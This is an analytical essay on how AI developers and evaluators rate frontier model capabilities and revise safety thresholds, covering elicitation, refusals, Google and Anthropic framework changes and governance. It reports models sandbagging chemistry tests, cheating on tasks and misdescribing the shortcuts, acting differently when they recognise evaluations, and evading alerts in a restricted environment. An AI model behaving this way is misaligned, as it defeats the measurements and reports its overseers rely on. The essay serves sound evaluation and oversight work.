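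When elicitation is weak, a score depends on the testers' software as much as on the model. In Anthropic's speed test, Claude Opus 4.6's result with an experimental scaffold was more than double its result with the standard one. A developer with a cutoff between the two results would have ruled out the capability only if it had used the standard scaffold. Testers usually try several scaffolds and count the best result, but nobody knows how much better the next one would be. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* says the company was not highly confident in how well it had elicited its models' sabotage skills.

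A limit on time or computation has a similar effect. If AISI had stopped GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy after 40 hours, just short of the median of 42.6, it would have recorded about half of the 11 successes as failures. Testers can check for this error by plotting results against the budget. If they are still improving at the limit, as they were for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the score is a lower bound.

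Counting refusals as failures can hide a large change between models. For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI tested whether models could leave a simulated restricted environment without setting off an alert. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried, while earlier models stayed below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, even though AISI was testing a version without safeguards. If refusals counted as failures, its success rate would be about 16%, hardly better than that of earlier models.

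Leaving the refusals out, as AISI did, assumes that the model would have done equally well in the runs it refused. The right figure is 16% if it would have failed all of those runs, and 80% if it would have succeeded in all of them. Both figures are rough, because the 64% refusal rate covers all the environments and the 45% success rate covers only the least protected one. Developers can narrow the range by testing a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably for this purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists distinguishing refusals from inability as a practice that makes comparisons between models more accurate.

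### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition of a test as a test, is harder to correct for, because testers often don't know whether it raises or lowers the result. It also seems to be growing. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check how often this awareness shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and in between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, without which testers can't use the 43% to correct a score.

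Evidence conflicts on whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes how misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That suggests the model had behaved better because it recognised the tests. Google DeepMind researchers report in *models may behave worse when eval aware* that Gemini sometimes behaves worse, taking unethical actions while clearly reasoning that the scenario is fictional.

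OpenAI also found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. Depending on the model, they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

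The models' success rates varied widely with what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was to resist malicious instructions. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, but it suggests that a wrong guess about a test's purpose can lower a model's score even when the model has no intention to deceive.

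These results all concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability rating concerns what it can do. The main worry for a rating is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «κλέβει» στα τεστ*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a model found information that very high chemistry scores would be an obstacle to release, and then deliberately answered several questions wrong. The experiment shows that sandbagging can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary tests.

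According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report takes seriously the possibility that a model might underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by building them from real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep parallel lines of argument so that its conclusions do not depend on those tests alone.

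When a model scores below a weaker one, that is a warning sign that is easy to spot. Claude Opus 4 did so on a test of hiding sabotage. *nostalgebraist's shortform* says that deliberate underperformance was probably not the reason, but that it was odd that Anthropic had not raised the question.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of CBRN risks, but not in its cyber assessment. Mowshowitz, reviewing the report on thezvi, concludes that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon and that its effect is unclear, with evidence in both directions. He also quotes Argon reasoning that it must not hijack a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The model behaved well in that case, but at least partly because it expected researchers to be watching. If the effect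 of awareness on Argon's biology results is unclear, Google can better support "cannot rule out" than a finding that the model is below the threshold.

Further training can sometimes recover ability that a model is hiding. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a study by Ryd and colleagues that tested this. One team trained an open model to give plausible but wrong answers on command, which it did up to 90% of the time. Another team tried to recover the model's full performance using only weaker models as supervisors and ten verified answers. Training on the weaker models' answers, followed by reinforcement learning, recovered 88% to 99% of that performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, and training on the weakest supervisor's answers without reinforcement learning recovered only 40% in mathematics. A developer that tries one method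 and sees no improvement therefore has little reason to conclude that the model was already showing its full ability.

### Scores that are too high

A model may have seen a test's answers in its training data. That may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra's score for exploiting browser flaws fell from 100% to 31.5% on flaws newer than its knowledge cutoff, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. Developers can write new tasks, as OpenAI did here, but these work only until a later model trains on them. Developers can also remove test material from the training data, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

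A model can also get a high score by taking a shortcut that skips the intended work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in an environment that tempted the models to take a shortcut, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Adding a line that told the model it was in a benchmark barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, to 53%, but cut Fable 5.2's to 7%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

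The main check on shortcuts is to read what the model did, because its own account is not enough. In other runs, Fable 5.2 described its solutions so misleadingly that peralice at first mistook correct reports of cheating for grader errors.

Some shortcuts still show real skill. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed one of OpenAI's cyber tests by a route the designers had not planned, which OpenAI called "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Exploiting an overlooked weakness is part of what a cyber threshold describes, so this counts as a real success when rating cyber capability. In a programming test, the same behaviour would be evidence of hacking skill but not of programming skill.

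### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its software tasks, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

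The ratings in this table depend on two invented thresholds, an alert threshold at 40 hours and a capability threshold at 160 hours (four working weeks).

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Equivalent in full-time work | Rating it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | About a day and a half | Below |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Nearly two weeks | Approaching on the central estimate; cannot rule out on the interval |
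| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Nearly seven weeks | At threshold |

The estimates differ so much because the long tasks largely determine where a strong model's success rate falls to 50%. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the remaining data put practically no upper limit on the estimate.

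Each method also has its own bias, and METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, a model gets no credit for tasks it could have done honestly. If METR drops the runs with cheating, the remaining tasks may be the ones on which the model had less need to cheat. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it skipped, and the estimate lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get different figures under slightly different instructions.

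Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That figure is the most plausible of the three, but only because it agrees with what people already believed about the model.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for a threshold as distant as fully automated AI research, since even a time horizon of 270 hours on software tasks would not show that a model could run a research programme. The same argument would be weak for a nearer threshold, because developers most need to catch models that break the trend.

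METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An early example is Fable 5.2, from another developer, whose lower rate of shortcuts could mean that it is more honest or that it is better at recognising tests.

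### Why a failure proves less than a success

Poor elicitation, short runs, refusals and deliberate underperformance all make a model fail tasks it could have completed. They weaken rule-out evidence, which consists mostly of failures. They weaken rule-in evidence much less, because a model cannot produce a working exploit by refusing or holding back.

Suppose that a developer sees a 20% chance, before a test, that its model has a capability. Let h be the chance that a capable model fails the test anyway, and s the chance that an incapable model passes it through a shortcut or from memory. Then

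chance of capability after a failure = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8(1 − s))

chance of capability after a success = 0.2(1 − h) / (0.2(1 − h) + 0.8s)

| Capable models that fail (h) | Incapable models that pass (s) | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 1.2% | 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 25% |

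If incapable models never pass a test, a pass proves that the model has the capability, however badly the testers elicited it. A failure is strong evidence against the capability only if capable models rarely fail. If they fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable from 20% to just 13%, which may still be high enough to justify safeguards. Spurious passes make a pass weaker evidence. If incapable models pass 30% of the time and capable models fail 5% of the time, a failure is still good evidence, but with the same 20% starting chance, a model that passes is more likely than not to lack the capability.

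Testers can usually detect spurious successes more easily than misleading failures. They can run an exploit again, read the code or set a new version of the task. A failure often gives them less to examine, because a model that withholds the right answer to a chemistry question may give the same wrong answer as one that can't produce it. The difference is smaller on long tasks, where a shortcut may be hard to find among thousands of actions.

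### How wide a margin these errors would need

A developer that still wants to rely on failures can widen its safety margin. METR's middle estimate is 6.3 times its lowest, and its highest is about 24 times its lowest. If a test could understate a model by a factor of 6.3, the mark for the invented 160-hour threshold would have to be at about 25 hours. A factor of 24 would put it at about 7 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be past that even on the lowest estimate. Both marks would have to be lower still to allow for progress between tests. Even a factor of two, about the size of the scaffold effect on Opus 4.6, would put the mark at half the threshold.

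These are illustrations, because nobody can yet compute the right factor. The available measurements come from different models and tests, and some are in percentage points while others are in hours or multiples of speed. Company reports are also hard to combine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. The errors also overlap, since further training might both remove refusals and draw out hidden skill. Multiplying the separate gaps would then count part of the error twice.

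Testers can't measure how far a score falls short without knowing the model's true ability, which is what they are trying to find out. Ryd and colleagues could measure the shortfall because they had created it. Past measurements also become outdated. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one may look artificial to the next.

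Deliberate underperformance might depend on where the developer sets the mark. Underperforming would help a model avoid restrictions only if its true score were above the mark, so tests of weaker models could show no shortfall. A developer can base a minimum margin on the largest gap it has measured in its recent models, but it has no comparable way to set a maximum.

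## Changing a rating, and changing the threshold

Since tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities, developers should expect to revise some of their ratings. A rating may change because the developer has learned more about the same model, is now rating a different model, or has rewritten the threshold. Readers who see only the announced rating cannot tell which of these happened.

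Suppose again that a threshold is at 70 points, tests are off by up to 5 points, and a model scores 67, so its developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A few months later, the developer announces that its leading model is below the threshold. The developer may have run a better test that puts the original model at 60, released a new model that scores 62, or moved the threshold to 75. The better test would show that the original model was less capable than the developer feared. Moving the threshold would let later models gain another five points before the stricter rules apply, without adding any evidence about what a model can do.

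OpenAI's upgrade of Astra to Critical fairly clearly reflects new evidence, because the wording of the threshold stayed the same. Google's biology ratings in the second half of 2025 are harder to interpret, because the evidence, the model and the threshold all changed within four months.

### The doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), Google DeepMind placed the model past the alert threshold for CBRN weapons and said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold itself.

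The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches for some parts of the process. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry benchmark in the card.

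Other results were more reassuring. The model's answers did not consistently get a user through all the crucial steps, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. "Cannot rule out" was a sensible rating for these mixed results, since an attacker who gets a lot of help with some steps may still fail at another.

Google DeepMind released the model with filters, monitoring and an internal safety case, which its safety council reviewed before launch. The company already protected the weights at the level it recommended for a model at the threshold.

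In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the threshold. It published no other evidence for the downgrade and did not say when it had done the analysis, which tests it had used or what had resolved the doubt. Outsiders therefore know much less about the reasons for the downgrade than about Google's concerns in August.

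The same report suggests two possible reasons. Google had seen preliminary results from Active Site's laboratory trial, and its tests of Gemini 3 Pro had found little uplift. If a model at least as strong gives attackers little help, Deep Think probably doesn't give them much either. But Google cited this evidence for its rating of Gemini 3 Pro, not for its downgrade of Deep Think, and the only model it named from the trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

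### Google's old and new wording

Between the two reports, on 22 September 2025, Google published version 3.0 of its framework, with a new definition of the CBRN threshold.

| Part of the threshold | Google, February 2025 | Google, September 2025 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Low-resourced | Low to medium resourced | Easier to reach, because it covers more attackers |
| Help | Significant assistance with scientific protocols that have good and bad uses | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Unclear, because Google keeps the details of its scenarios secret |
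| Result | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at a severe scale | Probably harder to reach |
| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI | None |

The biggest change is from ability to expected harm, which also depends on how often people attempt an attack. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and someone makes an attempt once every ten years. Doubling the chance could well count as a substantial increase in ability. The additional expected harm is 0.1% of 10,000 deaths, which is 10 deaths per attempt, or one death a year. Whether the model meets the new threshold depends on whether one expected death a year is harm "at a severe scale".

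A good argument for the new wording is that a developer reacting to every doubling of a tiny chance may put strict safeguards on models that add almost nothing to the danger. But the new wording is harder to test, because no experiment on a model can measure how many people will attempt an attack. A change in Google's estimate of that number could change the rating even if the model and its scores stayed the same.

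Google explained the revision only briefly. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance and safeguards. Version 3.0 lists the earlier versions but not the changes, so readers have to compare the texts to find them.

Google had, however, given part of its reason in February 2025, before it tested Deep Think. It wrote that its thresholds were deliberately conservative and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. This counts against the suspicion that Google invented the reason when a model came too close. But a conservative threshold is meant to be reached early, so it gives no extra protection if the developer removes the caution as soon as a model gets near.

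The same revision changed the cyber threshold. The old version required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. The new version uses the same measure of expected harm as the CBRN threshold and compares with having no generative AI. The new baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, but without the factor of ten, outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model has reached it. Gemini 3 Pro still crossed the cyber alert threshold under the new framework, so the revision did not lower all of Google's ratings.

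### How much of the change came from each source

Google published ratings for only two of the four combinations of model and threshold wording, so readers cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of the new threshold. They could if Google had rated both models under both wordings.

| Model | Wording of February 2025 | Wording of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Past the alert threshold; at first "cannot rule out", later "not reached" | No separate rating |
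| Gemini 3 Pro | No rating | Below the alert threshold |

Even the top left entry is partly an inference. Google does not say which wording it applied when it cleared Deep Think, but it describes that finding before it discusses the updated framework, which suggests it used the old wording. If so, the change from "cannot rule out" to "not reached" came entirely from new analysis of the same model.

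Deep Think was past the alert threshold, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below it. Yet in Google's published tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, especially on questions about cloning DNA, and about as well on the virology test. Going by these scores alone, its rating should have stayed the same or risen. Most or all of the drop therefore seems to have come from the new standard, and Google attributes the result to a framework that is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

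The new standard included a new method. In August, Google's experts estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. For Gemini 3 Pro, they tried to get information from the model that would help an attacker more than a prepared summary of what was on the web. A model that quickly brings together scattered public information might rate high by the first method and low by the second. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the drop came from the new wording and how much from the new method.

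The lower rating made little immediate difference to users, because Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But its framework no longer required a safety case for the model in this domain. A year later, Google again could not rule out that a model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the biological threshold. This is some evidence that Google had not simply set the threshold too high for its models to reach.

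### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. CBRN-3 was about helping people with basic technical training, and was the threshold at issue with Claude Opus 4. CBRN-4, added in March 2025, was about helping state programmes. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced them with a threshold for known weapons (CB-1 in Anthropic's system cards) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

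CB-1 keeps most of the wording of CBRN-3 but covers only chemical and biological weapons, and it adds a requirement that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped a beginner build a radiological weapon could have met the old threshold but cannot meet the new one. Anthropic does not discuss this change in its explanation of the rewrite.

The threshold for more advanced weapons has changed twice.

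| Part of the threshold | CBRN-4, 2025 | CB-2, February 2026 | CB-2, since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Substantially uplifts weapons development | Significantly helps to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment |
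| Harm | No fixed scale | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In May, Anthropic lowered the harm required to meet the threshold, but the model must now stand in for a scarce expert, not just help a great deal. A model that saves a team of biologists a year of work but cannot do what the specialist does does not meet the current threshold. It could have met CBRN-4, which mentioned speeding up existing processes, and might have met the February version if the weapon was destructive enough.

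Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat better. The new wording is also easier to test, because testers could give one team the model and another a specialist, and see whether the first team does as well. "Significantly helps" doesn't specify a comparison like this. The new wording is clearer, but that doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Anthropic could also have written a clear threshold for the model that saves a year.

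Anthropic also changed what it would do if a model reached the threshold. For CBRN-4, it expected to require the ASL-4 safeguards, which were stricter than those on Opus 4. For CB-2, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and plans to propose ways for policymakers to detect such threats early. It now presents security against well-resourced attackers as a recommendation to the whole industry. A developer can therefore reduce what a rating requires without changing the rating or the threshold's definition.

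### The pledge to pause

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In the current policy, it commits to delay in only two situations, both involving a model at the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors. In the second, all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

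A model that reached CB-2 but not the threshold for AI research would therefore trigger neither commitment. In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause in other cases, but it has not promised to.

The argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic (2026) added that it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements of the higher levels. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that nobody can yet secure a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

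This is a strong argument against promising an indefinite halt that other companies would ignore. It is a weaker argument against keeping any firm limit, because Anthropic's commitments also influence its competitors. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. If competitors follow Anthropic when it makes a commitment, they may also follow when it withdraws one.

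### Whether Anthropic settled the rating of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's precautionary rating of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was provisional. Anthropic's recorded policy updates between then and July 2026 contain no finding on whether the model had reached CBRN-3.

Anthropic came closest to answering this in February 2026, when it described a "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. It had supported Active Site's laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous. Anthropic did not name Opus 4, but it was describing a question that was still open nine months after that model's release.

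The rewritten policy then removed most of the reason to answer that question. CBRN-3 no longer exists, and Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whether or not it ever confirms that a model has the capability. This is a cautious outcome for users and the public, but the provisional rating ended without a result, so it didn't establish how strong a model has to be to give a beginner real help.

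Because of the rewrite, version 3.4 also no longer contains the 2025 rule that required Anthropic to apply the stricter safeguards when in doubt. Instead, Anthropic must discuss in its risk reports whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds. This change matters little for CB-1, where the safeguards are already permanent, but it matters a good deal for CB-2, because a developer that is unsure could truthfully report that it does not believe its model has crossed the threshold.

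### The charge of moving thresholds

Garrison Lovely questioned in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. His example was Anthropic's promise about ASL-4, which the company withdrew in March 2025. Anthropic's main version history page did not explicitly mention the withdrawal, but a document linked from that page did. Anthropic replied that it could not simply change the policy at any time, because its board has to approve changes after consulting a separate trust.

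Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions also look convenient, because they relaxed rules that the company had fallen short of. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the testing interval to six months. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer in effective compute that its policy mentioned, and the new policy dropped that figure.

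Developers reply that the early definitions were guesses. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could replicate itself and survive independently. In 2024, the company turned this trigger into a checkpoint that only prompts further tests and preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it came to understand the threats better, and that it no longer thought this level of capability required ASL-3. It also argued that the three-month deadline had made teams test often instead of well, and that nobody could yet predict precisely how wide the buffer should be.

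The reply is partly convincing. Nobody in 2023 could have known exactly which capabilities would prove dangerous, and a company that never corrected its first guesses would waste effort on the wrong risks. Lovely himself accepts that updating a framework in light of new information is reasonable. But if the old thresholds were guesses, the finding that earlier models were below them was less reassuring than it seemed. A developer that uses this defence when a model gets close to a threshold should apply the same doubt to the models it has already cleared.

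### Criteria for a legitimate revision

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can check how it made a change. A developer that honestly corrects a threshold should be able to meet three conditions:

- it announces the change before it knows the result that the change affects
- it also reports the result under the old standard
- its reason would have led to the same change if that had raised the rating

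Google's September 2025 revision only partly meets the timing condition. Google published the new wording about two months before it rated Gemini 3 Pro, but after the worrying result for Deep Think. It had also tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and only Google knows which results it had when it chose the wording. A developer that tests continuously will always have some results, so a strict version of this condition would forbid nearly every change. A more practical version would let the developer apply a looser standard only to models it starts testing after announcing it.

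Google did not meet the condition on reporting, since it gave no rating of Gemini 3 Pro under the old wording. Meeting it would have taken little work, because the experts had already examined the model and Google could have asked them whether the model substantially increased a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause a mass casualty event. A developer that worries about confusing readers with results under a standard it considers wrong could stop reporting them after one or two models, but it should still include the comparison for the first model affected.

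The third condition is the hardest to check because it concerns a hypothetical case, but a developer's record gives some indication. If first guesses were as likely to be too lax as too strict, five honest corrections would all loosen the rules about 3% of the time. But Google deliberately chose conservative thresholds, so honest corrections should loosen them more often than not. Neither company has changed its rules in only one direction. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation and chose a stricter baseline for cyber. Anthropic added CBRN-4 and a threshold for AI research, but later withdrew its pledge to pause.

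A company can meet all these conditions and still make the public less safe. Anthropic announced that it was giving up the pledge before it had ever had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. It published its reasons and left the old policy online for comparison. But its promise for a model that reaches CB-2 is now weaker than its 2025 promise for one that reached CBRN-4.

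## Who decides a rating, and who can check it

The companies that build the models also rate them, so how much to trust a rating depends on who inside the company decides it and whether anyone outside could find a mistake in it.

### Inside the companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of the three large developers. Before a release, staff compile the model's test results, and anything that affects how to read them, into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

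The group cannot stop a release. The same executive appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board's oversight is the strongest check in the procedure, but it works only if the board learns of a problem in time, and much of its information will come from the people whose decision it is reviewing.

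OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The framework has no rule for recording disagreement. If the group split five to four on whether a model was at Critical, the chair would decide, and the record might not show the split. Useful evidence would then be lost, because disagreement among well-informed people is a sign that "cannot rule out" may be the right rating. Members might speak less freely if the company recorded their names, but it could record only the vote count.

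OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but doesn't say how many will be. Version 2 of the framework still requires the group to review the model for external releases.

Google's framework leaves the decision on whether a release is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not specify who gives the capability rating or what happens when reviewers disagree. In a separate report on its AI work, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance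 section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. That seems fair, since a reader cannot tell from the framework whether the people who rate a model are independent of those who want to launch it.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to make a written case that a model was far enough below a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case succeeded. If they chose to release the model, they had to send the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the staff report and any feedback from inside or outside the company. Of the three procedures, this came closest to recording dissent, because the board received critical comments along with the decision. The public did not see those comments. Since February 2026, Anthropic's risk reports have set out its view of whether it has crossed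 its thresholds. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 staff survey showed how much can depend on the company's own interpretation of the answers.

### What outside testers get to see

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a UK government recommendation that thresholds be defined so that observers with access to the same information would agree on whether a model has met one. Ratings fall short of this standard because outsiders rarely have the same information as the developer, and even when they do, they may disagree about what words like "many" or "meaningful" mean. Outside testing can give outsiders more information, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about wording.

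Developers mostly decide for themselves when to allow independent evaluation. OpenAI promises it when the company judges that a model needs deeper testing and when independent evaluation is "available and feasible". It made a firmer promise for Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. A promise made before the results are known is more useful because the company cannot cancel the outside tests if it expects bad results.

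Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes in detail the access one developer gave external evaluators. They used the model through its API with the safety filters off. The longest continuous access any of them had before a release was between three and five weeks. Their query limit was higher than ordinary customers'.

Five weeks is enough for most automated tests but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which ran for eight weeks. Twelve runs at GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy would take about three weeks if a query limit forced the testers to do them one at a time. Turning off the filters also doesn't remove refusals that the developer has trained into the model.

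Outside testing is also uneven across domains. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate heading for independent external testing under weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, but not in its assessments against the thresholds for AI research and stealth. A second opinion would be especially valuable in those domains, where a company relies heavily on its own experience or a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

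### Outsiders who checked a rating

Most outside testers supply evidence and leave the rating to the developer. Irregular, for example, found that Astra had not broken into any fully hardened target. This result counts against OpenAI's positive finding, but OpenAI itself weighed it against the other results.

METR has judged two ratings itself. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research was very low, and with OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical for self-improvement. In both cases it saw material that was not in the published reports, including Anthropic's survey questions and some of OpenAI's scores.

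METR could accept both conclusions despite its doubts about some of the evidence, because it had other reasons to think the models were far from being able to fully automate AI research. If a model were close to its threshold, a reviewer with the same access might be unable to tell whether the developer was right.

A reviewer can also check a developer's argument without testing the model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's public safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its overseers. Safety cases of this kind are closely related to ratings. Pistillo points out that a framework that lets a developer release a model that falls below a capability threshold relies on an unstated argument that the model is safe because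 it lacks the capability.

Barrett and colleagues examined the case using Assurance 2.0, a method for reviewing safety arguments that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop, and they raised substantive concerns. Anyone can repeat this kind of review from the published text. Reviewers can find a missing step or an unsupported assumption this way, but not a test result that the developer left out. Developers therefore need both kinds of check, and publishing an argument is the easier of the two. Most ratings come with only a few sentences of reasoning, which gives reviewers much less to examine.

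### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The state laws in the table focus on disclosure.

| Rule | When a model reaches a threshold | When a model is only near one |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Apply the safeguards planned for that tier, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Forecast when a model will pass the next tier, keep a safety margin, and act if the risk will soon be unacceptable |
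| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Follow the developer's own published framework | No duty beyond what that framework contains |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

Under the Code, a developer's risk tiers must be measurable, be based mainly on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so there is always a next tier to measure distance from. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This is the clearest legal duty that arises from nearness to a tier, and it concerns nearness in time.

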